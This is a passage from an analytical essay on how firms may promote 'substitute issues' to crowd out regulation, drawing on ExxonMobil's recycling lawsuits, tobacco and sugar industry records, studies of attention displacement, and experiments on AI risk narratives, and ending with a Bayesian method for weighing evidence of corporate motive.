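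These statements differ in what they prove. Someone can think that recycling isn't a permanent solution and still think it worth doing, and a speaker who admits doubts at a conference is at least not hiding them from colleagues. The Exxon Chemical executive's remark is more damaging because it suggests that the company valued recycling for something other than the amount of plastic it recycled, though the remark doesn't show what that was.

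The center's announcement of the report, *New Report Makes the Case for Legal Action* (2024), says the research lays the foundation for potential lawsuits, so the report's quotations are probably the most incriminating ones available. An industry group, America's Plastic Makers, replied that the report relied on decades-old technology and misrepresented what recycling can do now. Its president, Ross Eisenberg, said the group wanted all plastic packaging in the United States to be "reused, recycled, recovered by 2040", according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2024).

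The first big test in court is California's lawsuit against ExxonMobil, the world's largest producer of the polymers used in single-use plastics. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco in September 2024, alleging that it had deceived the public about recycling for 50 years. He said in a statement that it had promoted recycling as a solution when it "clearly knew this wasn't possible" (Fortune, 2024). Bonta wants the court to stop the deceptive claims, impose penalties and make the company pay into a pollution clean-up fund. Four environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, filed a similar suit.

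Much of the dispute is about "advanced recycling", which mostly means pyrolysis, the use of heat to break plastic down into raw materials or fuel. ProPublica had examined ExxonMobil's claim that the process turned discarded plastic into new fruit cups, and found that products made this way contain very little recycled plastic. The lawsuit cited this work and alleged an even larger gap between the company's advertising and its products.

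ExxonMobil defends itself by saying that advanced recycling works. It told reporters that "suing people makes headlines but doesn't solve the plastic waste problem", according to Claims Journal (2024). It also blamed California's own recycling system, according to Environmental Health News' *California takes ExxonMobil to court over decades of plastic pollution deception*. This reply has some basis, since cities and states collect and sort household waste, and a producer could have expected them to achieve better results.

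ExxonMobil said in 2024 that it had processed more than 60 million pounds of plastic waste through advanced recycling, and that it aimed to be able to process about a billion pounds a year by the end of 2026 if public policy was supportive. Fortune (2024) compared those figures with an estimate that the company made 6 million tonnes of new single-use plastic in 2021. Sixty million pounds is about 27,000 tonnes, or less than half of one per cent of that year's output, and a billion pounds is about 450,000 tonnes, or under 8 per cent. So even if the process works as the company says, it could still handle only a small part of the plastic the company makes.

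More than two years after Bonta filed the case, the courts were still deciding where to hear it. ExxonMobil moved it to federal court, which companies usually prefer, and in February 2025 Judge Richard Seeborg sent it back to state court. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Loses Bid to Move California Plastic Suit to Federal Court* (2025) describes the order, in which he found no basis for federal jurisdiction. The company appealed the following month.

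A federal appeals court heard the argument on 18 May 2026. ExxonMobil's lawyer, Paul Clement, said the state was complaining about plastic in navigable waters, which are a matter for federal courts. The state replied that the case was mainly about the recycling claims and that water pollution was "a small sliver" of it. According to Courthouse News' *ExxonMobil fights to send California pollution deception lawsuit back to federal court*, one judge doubted the company's argument and another pressed the state. As of early December 2026 there was no reported decision.

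The environmental groups' suit got a little further. In September 2025 Judge Seeborg let them proceed with their claim that ExxonMobil had created a public nuisance by spreading plastic through California, as Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Must Defend Sierra Club's California Nuisance Lawsuit* (2025) reported. He found that they had not adequately alleged a breach of the state's unfair competition law, and gave them 30 days to try again.

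ExxonMobil has also sued Bonta in Texas for defamation over his criticism of its recycling. In February 2026 Judge Michael Truncale refused to dismiss that case and left for later the question of whether Bonta had spoken in good faith. He dismissed related claims against the environmental groups, according to The Financial Express' *Exxon Mobil can sue California attorney general over recycling* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether any party's statements about plastic were true.

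By November 2026 ExxonMobil was subpoenaing years of records from scientists who were not involved in a plastics lawsuit against it, according to *Exxon targets scientists with subpoenas in response to a plastics lawsuit* (Sanders, 2026). Sanders writes for a publication of the Center for Climate Integrity, so she isn't a neutral observer. If California's case reaches the same stage, the state will be able to demand the company's internal papers, much as happened at the start of the tobacco archives.

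Recycling also shows a weakness in the rough test for telling a substitute remedy from a substitute issue, because the test is based on what a measure would do if fully adopted. If everyone recycled all their plastic, there would be far less plastic waste, so recycling easily passes as a substitute remedy, and so does a carbon tax. But a firm that expects full adoption to be impossible can promote either one at little cost, and the remedy will do as little about the harm as a substitute issue would. The test should also take into account how much of the measure the firm expects to happen.

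### Comparing the evidence on intent and effect

| Episode | Main evidence | Intent | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil's advertorials | Word counts in public and internal documents | Weak: other motives could explain much of the pattern | Not measured |
| The carbon tax | Covert recording of one lobbyist | Strong on insincerity, moderate on displacement | Little evidence; direct lobbying is a simpler explanation |
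| Cigarettes and furniture | Tobacco documents, tax records, death records | Strong for cigarette makers, weak for chemical companies | Suggestive: a long delay with several possible causes |
| Plastic recycling | Industry papers that campaigners selected | Moderate: good evidence of doubt, less of purpose | Unproved, and not the main question in court |

The cigarette makers' campaign provides the best evidence of intent because records from several sources agree on what the companies wanted. The companies gave money to fire officials, wrote down why, and paid a man who steered those officials' attention towards furniture. McCoy was just as frank, but his evidence is weaker because it comes from one employee speaking on one afternoon.

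None of the four comes close to showing an effect on regulation. California may eventually have to prove that ExxonMobil's statements caused harm, and Clement told the appeals court that the state would struggle to do so. But the state argues that the statements led consumers to buy more single-use plastic, and a court could accept this argument without deciding whether legislators would otherwise have restricted plastic production.

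The history of fire-safe cigarettes could support a better test, because states passed laws requiring them at different times. A researcher could compare when these laws passed in states where fire officials took tobacco money and in states where they didn't. As with the industry's youth campaigns, the states would need to have been equally close to acting beforehand. Even then, the comparison would measure only the combined effect of the industry's friendships with fire officials. Separating the effect of the furniture argument from that of the grants would require states that had one without the other.

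## Experiments and attention data: does one issue push out another?

The tobacco, oil and chemical cases don't prove that a substitute issue takes attention away from the target issue, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the campaigns. Researchers have made more progress on this question by studying events that lobbyists didn't arrange.

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, and American television news covered the shooting but not the storm. The US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg,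 2007) tested whether this pattern held across 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002.

### Disaster relief during the Olympics

Comparing disasters that made the news with disasters that didn't would be misleading. Severe disasters get more coverage and more relief, so the two would go together even if coverage had no effect on relief. Relief could also cause coverage, if officials alert reporters to disasters they already plan to help with.

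Eisensee and Strömberg avoided both problems by looking for things that fill the news but are unrelated to how severe a foreign disaster is. They used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three segments. (On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, it was 16.5 minutes.) They checked that neither was related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected.

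A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. The drop in relief is large, since only about one disaster in five received any. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

The effect was concentrated among borderline cases. For disasters that the networks would cover only on a slow news day, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 68 percentage points, though the margin of error is wide and the true figure could be as low as about 20. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because a huge earthquake gets relief anyway and a small landslide almost never does. If legislatures behave similarly, a substitute issue would have the most effect on a target issue that they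 might or might not have taken up, and little effect on one they were certain to take up.

Eisensee and Strömberg also tested whether big events had distracted the officials themselves. When they removed the four summer Games that had caused political disputes, the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. When they removed the third of each year when news was heaviest, the estimates stayed about the same size or grew, though some were no longer statistically significant with fewer disasters in the sample. They concluded that other events crowded disasters out of the news, and that officials responded to the news.

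This is the best evidence that an unrelated subject can change what a government does. But it shows subjects competing for time in a half-hour broadcast, whereas the theory of substitution in a committee depends on competition for legislators' own time. The decision was also small. An ambassador could declare a disaster and spend up to $25,000 at once, but a law on AI models needs months of work by many people.

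Another of their results points away from displacement. The networks were more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, so coverage of one story increased coverage of related ones, at least in the short run. Present harms and catastrophic AI risk are more closely related than a flood and the Olympics, so the Olympics result may overstate how much the two AI issues compete.

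### A president who changes the subject

A politician who deliberately changes the subject is a closer parallel to a firm offering a substitute issue than the Olympics are, because the Olympics aren't held as a distraction. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, studied Donald Trump's first two years in office, when the special prosecutor Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign. They counted how often The New York Times and ABC's evening news mentioned Russia or Mueller each day, and how often Trump tweeted the words "China", "jobs" and "immigration", which they took to represent his preferred topics.

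Each extra ABC headline about the investigation was associated with about 0.2 more uses of those words on the same day. Each extra use was followed by about 0.4 fewer mentions of Russia or Mueller in the next day's Times.

Reverse causation is unlikely to explain either pattern. A tweet about jobs has little time to generate a story about Mueller the same day, and there's no obvious reason it would. In the second pattern, the tweets came a day before the coverage. If Trump had been tweeting because he expected bad stories, more tweets would have preceded more coverage, but Lewandowsky and colleagues found the opposite.

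A third factor is harder to rule out. On a day when the government announced tariffs on China, Trump would probably tweet about China, and the next day's paper would have less room for Mueller even if no editor had read the tweets. Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Brexit, which didn't threaten Trump. If busy news days were reducing coverage of everything else, coverage of Brexit should also have fallen after the tweets, but it didn't.

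Brexit is a less convincing comparison for the first pattern. The estimated rise in tweets for each extra Times article was larger for Brexit (0.028) than for Mueller (0.012), but the Brexit estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the Mueller figure. In a broader and more persuasive test, Lewandowsky and colleagues searched every pair of words in Trump's tweets for pairs that became more common as coverage of a topic increased and that preceded a fall in that coverage. Such pairs were 40 times as common for Mueller as for neutral topics such as football and gardening.

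The study provides fairly good evidence that Trump changed the subject when coverage was bad, but weaker evidence that this reduced the coverage. The fall in Times coverage was on the edge of statistical significance, and well short of it in one version of the model that estimated both patterns together. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less robust, and that their data can't show whether Trump was diverting attention deliberately.

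### Worry and attention during the pandemic

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Some research on the 2008 recession supported this, finding that concern about climate change fell as economic worries grew. The Covid pandemic was a much bigger test of this idea.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change is did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked during a lockdown whether climate change or Covid was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose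 climate change and 33 per cent chose Covid.

But people were talking about climate change much less. The share of British tweets with a location attached that contained the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" were only 1.5 per cent of the total in those months, too few to have halved climate's share just by enlarging the total.

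Tweet counts confirm this. Research by the political scientist Oleg Smirnov found that the number of tweets mentioning climate change fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had gained users, according to TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above*. The pandemic also halted the mass climate protests of 2019, which could explain some of the drop. But *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, which reports the research, also found fewer climate tweets on days when Covid cases and deaths were higher.

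In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

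*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on worry mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession. Catastrophic AI risk is a newer concern for most people, so other worries might push it out more easily, as seems to have happened with climate change in 2008.

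### Headlines about AI

The most direct experiments on AI are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), where Hoes and Gilardi tested the common claim that warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

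Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

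Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the group that read nothing. The last column is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

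| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
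| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which would be a distraction effect if it were reliable. It didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants and was partly designed to check the earlier results. The null results there are also fairly precise, as the published figures imply that the headlines are unlikely to have lowered any of the three ten-point ratings by more than about 0.2 points.

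In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes fairly summarized the findings by saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, and years of news coverage could have a different effect.

To assess the accusation that firms keep catastrophic risk off the agenda, researchers need to test the opposite effect, whether news about present harms makes people less concerned about catastrophe. The experiments included a suitable group, people who read only about immediate harms, but the article doesn't report an estimate of how those headlines changed concern about catastrophe. It only charts each group's average ratings in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so another researcher could calculate the effect without a new survey.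 Until someone does, the article doesn't establish that present harms don't distract from catastrophic risk.

There is some reason to expect a similar result in that direction. If reading about one danger from AI makes people warier of AI in general, headlines about biased software should leave concern about catastrophe unchanged or raise it slightly. But the effects needn't be symmetrical, because participants already rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, and a firmly held belief may be harder to shift than one people have barely considered.

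### What people search for and respond to

Google searches give a rough measure of attention outside experiments. Interest in extinction from AI jumped in the spring of 2023, after the call for a six-month pause and a public statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers and executives. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" didn't fall then. In a regression on search data from January 2022 onwards, when interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The regression assumes that nothing besides general interest in AI drove both kinds of search. That is doubtful for copyright, which had its own disputes in the news.

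After the spring, searches about extinction fell back while searches about bias and ethics kept rising. This pattern would appear if present harms were drawing attention away from catastrophic risk, but also if a burst of news had faded.

By 2025 some people who worried about AI catastrophe had decided to talk to the public about other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans that October. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest.

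This method can't measure displacement. Like polls about the most important problem, it lets one message gain only if others lose.

The results suggest that jobs and children would work best as substitute issues, since Schattschneider's theory implies that a firm should pick a problem people already care about. But weapons of mass destruction, which are also part of catastrophic AI risk, did better than existential risk and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Catastrophic risk may therefore be easier to keep off the agenda when people describe it as extinction rather than as a weapon.

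Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with AI's effects on jobs and children. They expect this to make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for rules that also reduce the most severe risks. Their search data offer some support, since Americans' searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when reports linked chatbots to suicides. But the searches don't show what kind of regulation people had in mind. If Trippenbach and colleagues are wrong, campaigners who follow their advice could themselves push catastrophic risk off the agenda.

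### From survey respondents to a committee

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence about what people believe, but weak evidence about what a legislature does. A survey respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, while a committee with ten hearing days has to divide them among issues. If it spends a day on AI fraud, it has one fewer for catastrophe, even if the hearing leaves its members more worried about catastrophe. The pandemic research found much the same combination in the public, whose worry held steady while their attention fell.

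A limited legislative calendar doesn't prove that one issue displaces another, since a committee can add days. To test for displacement, researchers would have to raise legislators' attention to present harms in some places but not others, then measure how much attention catastrophic risk received in each.

American state legislatures would suit this experiment best because they have 99 chambers. A university could offer a randomly chosen half of them accurate briefings on AI fraud, expert witnesses and a draft bill. Over the following session, researchers would record the number of hours, rather than the share of total time, that each chamber's committees spent on AI fraud, on catastrophic AI risk and on everything else.

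If the briefed chambers spent fewer hours on catastrophic risk than the others, the briefings displaced attention to it. If they spent the same number of hours on it but sat for longer overall, they expanded their capacity. If they spent more hours on it, attention to fraud carried over to catastrophic risk. Briefing a third group of chambers on something like road safety would test whether two AI issues compete with each other more than either competes with ordinary business.

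The study would have to be large. If chambers spend an average of four hours a session on catastrophic risk, with a standard deviation of four hours, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-hour fall requires about 16 × (4/1)², or 256, chambers in each of two groups, by a standard formula. With 99 chambers, the experiment would have to run for at least five sessions, or somewhat fewer if a chamber's past hours help predict its future ones. A single session could reliably detect only a fall of more than two hours, over half the average.

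A cheaper method would, as in the Olympics example, use an event whose timing no company chose. A shocking local case of harm from a chatbot, for instance, could raise attention to present harms in one state. Researchers could compare that state's committees with those of similar states and check whether catastrophic risk lost more time where the calendar was already full. Companies might respond to the same case with more lobbying, however, so the researchers would need lobbying records to separate the two effects. Neither method would show how much a company's own campaign could achieve, since a company can keep lobbying for years and offer legislators campaign money as well as information.

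## Which signs would distinguish substitution from other motives

An experiment on state legislatures could show whether one AI issue takes time from another, but not why a company promoted either. Investigators have to infer the motive from what the company did, and an innocent company might also do most of what a company substituting issues does.

A sign of substitution is an observable fact that is more likely if a firm is substituting issues than if it isn't. How much more likely depends on what else could explain the firm's behavior, and there are four main alternatives. The firm's staff may sincerely think fraud or child safety is more urgent. The firm may be building a coalition by supporting a cause its allies care about. It may be responding to reporters, customers and legislators who keep asking about the issue. Or it may openly oppose a rule on catastrophic AI risk, and mention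 the other issue only to argue that the rule would be a poor use of the government's time.

These explanations can overlap. A company might sincerely worry about fraud and also be glad that hearings on fraud leave less time for catastrophic risk. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to inferring causes from evidence within a single case, treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but a 2019 addendum accepts that they needn't be. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) recommends rewording overlapping explanations until only one can be true, for example by asking which motive predominated. On that wording, a company that would have campaigned against fraud anyway isn't substituting, even if it welcomes the distraction from catastrophic risk.

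### Seven signs

| Sign | Past case | Innocent explanation | Records that could reveal it in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements contradict public ones | The Tobacco Institute's 1991 paper on the purpose of its youth programmes | The writer was boasting, or disagreed with colleagues | Court discovery, whistleblower disclosures |
| The firm takes up the issue when the target gains ground | A youth campaign that cigarette makers ran in states considering marketing limits | The same events put both issues in the news | Advertising archives, lobbying filings |
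| The issue would cost the firm much less | Coca-Cola's promotion of exercise | Firms rarely volunteer for expensive causes | Cost estimates in comments on bills |
| The firm supports rules on the issue but opposes binding rules on the target | Cigarette makers' support for rules on furniture instead of cigarettes | The proposed rules on the target are badly designed | Comments on bills, committees' lists of supporters and opponents |
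| The firm offers the issue instead of the target, not alongside it | British American Tobacco's promotion of liver disease prevention in China | The firm is commenting only on what it knows best | Comments on bills, testimony |
| The firm hides its funding | Gray Robertson's tours to warn about sick buildings | Disclosure isn't customary, or allies fear abuse | Court discovery, whistleblower disclosures, advertising archives |
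| Attention to the target then falls | No clear case among companies; Donald Trump's tweets and coverage of the Mueller investigation come closest | Interest in most issues fades | Counts of hearing hours |

A private statement of purpose is by far the strongest of these signs. Collier calls this kind of evidence a smoking gun, because finding it confirms the accusation but not finding it weakens the accusation only somewhat. But the statement has to be about why the company promoted the other issue. If a developer's staff privately called a model dangerous while the company publicly called it safe, that would show that the company was dishonest about the model, but not why it was campaigning against fraud.

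Whistleblowers have already disclosed documents of this kind from technology companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe four Meta employees who gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. The employees also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. A company that takes similar advice about its lobbying may never produce a document that reveals its motive.

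Suspicious timing is harder to interpret, because a firm responding to public demand will also start talking about an issue when AI is in the news. Suppose a chatbot is implicated in a teenager's death, and legislators respond with one bill on child safety and another on the most capable models. A company that starts advertising about child safety that month could be responding to the death or to the bill on the most capable models. Investigators could distinguish these motives by looking at months when a bill on catastrophic risk advanced and little happened on child safety. If advertising about child safety also rose in those months, public demand wouldn't explain it.

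This comparison needs precise dates. Meta's and Google's archives of political advertisements show when an advertisement ran and who paid for it. Federal lobbying reports are less useful, since companies file them quarterly. Companies list bills and total spending in these reports but needn't disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each bill.

Low cost is what Collier calls a hoop test, which a true explanation must pass but many false ones also pass. A substitute issue that cost the firm as much as the target would defeat its purpose. But most good causes that companies support cost them little, so passing the test proves little. Investigators should also consider how likely the proposed rules are to be adopted, as with the carbon tax that ExxonMobil supported.

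Investigators learn more from a firm's record on binding rules if they follow it over time. Any single bill may have real faults, and opposing it for those faults is open opposition rather than substitution. If the firm supports the bill once legislators remove the fault it complained about, its objection was probably sincere. If it finds a new objection each time, the objections look more like pretexts, though this still wouldn't distinguish substitution from a general dislike of regulation.

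A firm that asks legislators to take up its issue instead of catastrophic risk suggests substitution rather than coalition building, because a company that supports child safety to please its allies has no need to ask legislators to drop anything else. A comment that urges a committee to take up child safety "rather than" catastrophic risk is therefore stronger evidence of substitution than one that recommends both. Recommending both does less to rule substitution out, because a company can easily add a paragraph on catastrophic risk to a submission and then lobby only on the rest.

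Hidden funding suggests the firm expected people to discount the message if they knew who had paid for it, but an unpopular company with a sincere message would expect the same. It also matters whether the firm only failed to mention its role or took steps to conceal it, such as by paying through an intermediary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the norms for disclosing industry money in technology research as lenient, so a missing disclosure in an AI paper is weak evidence of concealment.

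A fall in attention to the target issue is a sign that substitution worked, but it is weak evidence of motive. A firm can attempt substitution and fail, and legislators can lose interest in an issue for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

### The sugar industry and dietary fat

The sugar industry paid for a Harvard review that blamed fat for heart disease, and the case shows how several signs can appear together and still mislead people about what an industry achieved. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz traced the payments in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), using the papers of the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body. Evidence that sugar might contribute to heart disease had started to appear in the 1950s. In 1965 the foundation sponsored its first heart disease project, a literature review by three Harvard nutritionists. The foundation set the review's objective,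 contributed articles and received drafts. The New England Journal of Medicine published the review in 1967 without disclosing the foundation's role.

Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz interpret the review's emphasis on fat as a diversion, part of a research programme that "successfully cast doubt about the hazards of sucrose". Fat was a distracting cause rather than a substitute issue, but investigators face the same problem in judging motives. The timing was suspicious, the funding was hidden, and blaming fat did the sugar industry no harm.

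In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argued that this reading got the order of events wrong, according to *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. The Harvard team, led by Mark Hegsted, had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry later learned of the findings and paid the team to review the literature. Most experts already suspected fat, and nobody then required scientists to disclose such funding.

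In *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues replied that the reviewers had applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar. They argued that Hegsted's beliefs and publications might have been unfavourable to his meat and dairy sponsors, but that this had no bearing on their conclusions about bias in the review. They also denied having concluded that the review meaningfully shaped dietary science and policy. In a response printed beneath the letter, Johns and Oppenheimer quoted interviews in which members of the UCSF team had said that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". UCSF's announcement, *Sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016), had quoted Kearns as saying that the review helped shape public opinion and scientists' views of how to evaluate dietary risks.

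In much of this dispute, the two sides are addressing different questions. The documents are good evidence of what the foundation wanted, since Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* reports that the documents set out a clear objective of protecting sugar's reputation. The double standard, if there was one, is evidence that the review was biased. But neither the documents nor the double standard shows that the money caused the bias. Johns and Oppenheimer point out that reviews of the period usually reflected their authors' existing opinions, and that nobody has shown that this one would have been different without the sugar industry's involvement.

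A later history, *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, reports that Fredrick Stare, one of the three reviewers, had quietly received sugar industry money since 1944. If so, his opinions didn't come before the money. But the early project that the history names was about tooth decay, and the dairy industry paid for the study that implicated fat, so the earlier money doesn't show that the sugar industry bought the team's view of heart disease.

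A company can benefit from research without changing any scientist's mind, by paying those who already agree with it to do more work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. If an AI company funded research on discrimination, investigators would therefore need to know what the researchers published before they were funded. If the work was already under way, that would be evidence that the company didn't buy its conclusions, but the company might still have funded it as a distraction.

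### The Science for Profit Model

The sugar case is one of many in the literature on how companies influence science. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 works on eight industries, including tobacco, chemicals, fossil fuels and gambling, and sorted the companies' tactics into 19 strategies. One strategy, found in all eight industries, is to fund "safe" research, which may be sound but is on a subject that won't hurt the company. Some of this research draws attention to other causes of harm, like the tobacco industry's research on "nervous tension" as a cause of cancer. Some promotes substitute remedies, like the alcohol industry's research on alcohol education. The 19 strategies don't include promoting an unrelated issue to fill a legislature's time, which is unsurprising because the review was about science.

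The model helps investigators decide where to look. For example, Legg and colleagues found that companies in seven of the eight industries concealed their involvement in science, often through third parties. The model is much less useful for interpreting what investigators find, because Legg and colleagues searched for literature on companies' attempts to influence science. Their sample can't show how often companies without that aim fund safe research. If those companies fund it just as often, then funding it isn't evidence of an attempt to influence science.

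Some of the strategies are also opposites. Under the model, a company is manufacturing credibility if it advertises its links with a university and concealing its influence if it keeps them quiet. Legg and colleagues explain that companies choose whichever suits them at the time, which is plausible. But if investigators count both against a company, nothing it does about those links can count in its favour. Hidden funding can be a sign of substitution only if open funding would be evidence against it.

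A short list of documented strategies also does not mean that an industry behaves well. Legg and colleagues found all 19 strategies in the tobacco industry and 18 in chemicals, but only 12 in mining and other extractive industries and 10 in gambling. They warn that internal papers from tobacco and chemical companies became public through lawsuits, while evidence on gambling and mining is only starting to emerge. A low count for AI companies would be equally hard to interpret. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* applied the model to an organisation funded by Philip Morris International and called for more investigations to test and develop the model.

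### Combining the signs

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine signs, which is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

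Suppose an investigator has no reason to favour any of the five explanations, substitution or its four rivals, and so gives each a probability of 20 per cent. The odds of substitution are then 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The investigator next learns that the issue is cheaper for the firm, that the firm took it up at a suspicious time, and that an internal memo states the purpose. The figures are invented.

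| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of substitution | Probability of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| The issue is cheaper for the firm | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| The timing is suspicious | 2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| A memo states the purpose | 30 | 22.5 | 96% |

After the first two signs, the firm is still more likely to be innocent than not. Nearly all the evidence against it comes from the memo. The starting estimate also matters less once the memo is found. A sceptic who began at 5 per cent would reach 14 per cent after the first two signs and 83 per cent after the memo, while someone who began at 50 per cent would reach 75 per cent and then 99 per cent.

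Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent, both among firms that are substituting and among firms that aren't. This may well be false. Firms that respond to public demand might tend to choose cheap issues and to choose them when AI is in the news. Low cost and suspicious timing would then often occur together in these firms, so an investigator who already knew about the cost should learn less from the timing. If the ratio for timing fell from 2 to 1.2, the first two signs would raise the probability to only 31 per cent. Fairfield and Charman insist that the ratio for each piece of evidence must take account of the evidence already counted, though they admit that this can be extremely difficult.

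They also warn against comparing an explanation only with its negation. "Not substituting" covers four explanations, and a sign may count against some of them and not others. Suppose the chance of suspicious timing is 0.6 under substitution, 0.6 under public demand, 0.3 under coalition building, 0.2 under open opposition and 0.1 under sincere priorities. The average for the four rivals is 0.3, which gives the ratio of 2 in the table. But if all five explanations start with a probability of 20 per cent, the timing raises both substitution and public demand to 33 per cent. The investigator needs a different sign to tell those two apart.

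The ratio for the memo depends on who wrote it. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as the fact that a particular person said something, and asking how likely that person would be to say it under each explanation. A consultant who wants a contract might promise to keep a legislature busy whatever the firm's motive was. If that possibility reduced the ratio from 30 to 5, the final probability would be 79 per cent instead of 96.

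Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000, as decisive in research like this. The cheaper issue adds 1.8 decibels, the timing 3 and the memo 14.8, for a total of just under 20, so even this firm's case would fall well short of their standard. They concede that putting numbers on such evidence is somewhat arbitrary, and they see the method as mainly useful for training people's intuition and showing critics exactly where they disagree. A defender of the firm might, for instance, accept the memo as genuine and dispute only whether its author spoke for the company.

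Bayes' rule also shows that not finding a memo is stronger evidence against substitution when investigators have more access to the firm's files. Suppose outsiders have almost no access, so that a memo would come to light 3 per cent of the time if the firm were substituting and 0.1 per cent of the time if it weren't. Not finding one would reduce the probability of substitution only from 43 to 42 per cent. If a court had instead forced the firm to open its files, the chances might be 60 per cent and 2 per cent, and not finding a memo would reduce the probability from 43 to 23 per cent. In both cases, finding a memo would multiply the odds of substitution by 30.

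## Interviews, coded news and public comments on AI policy

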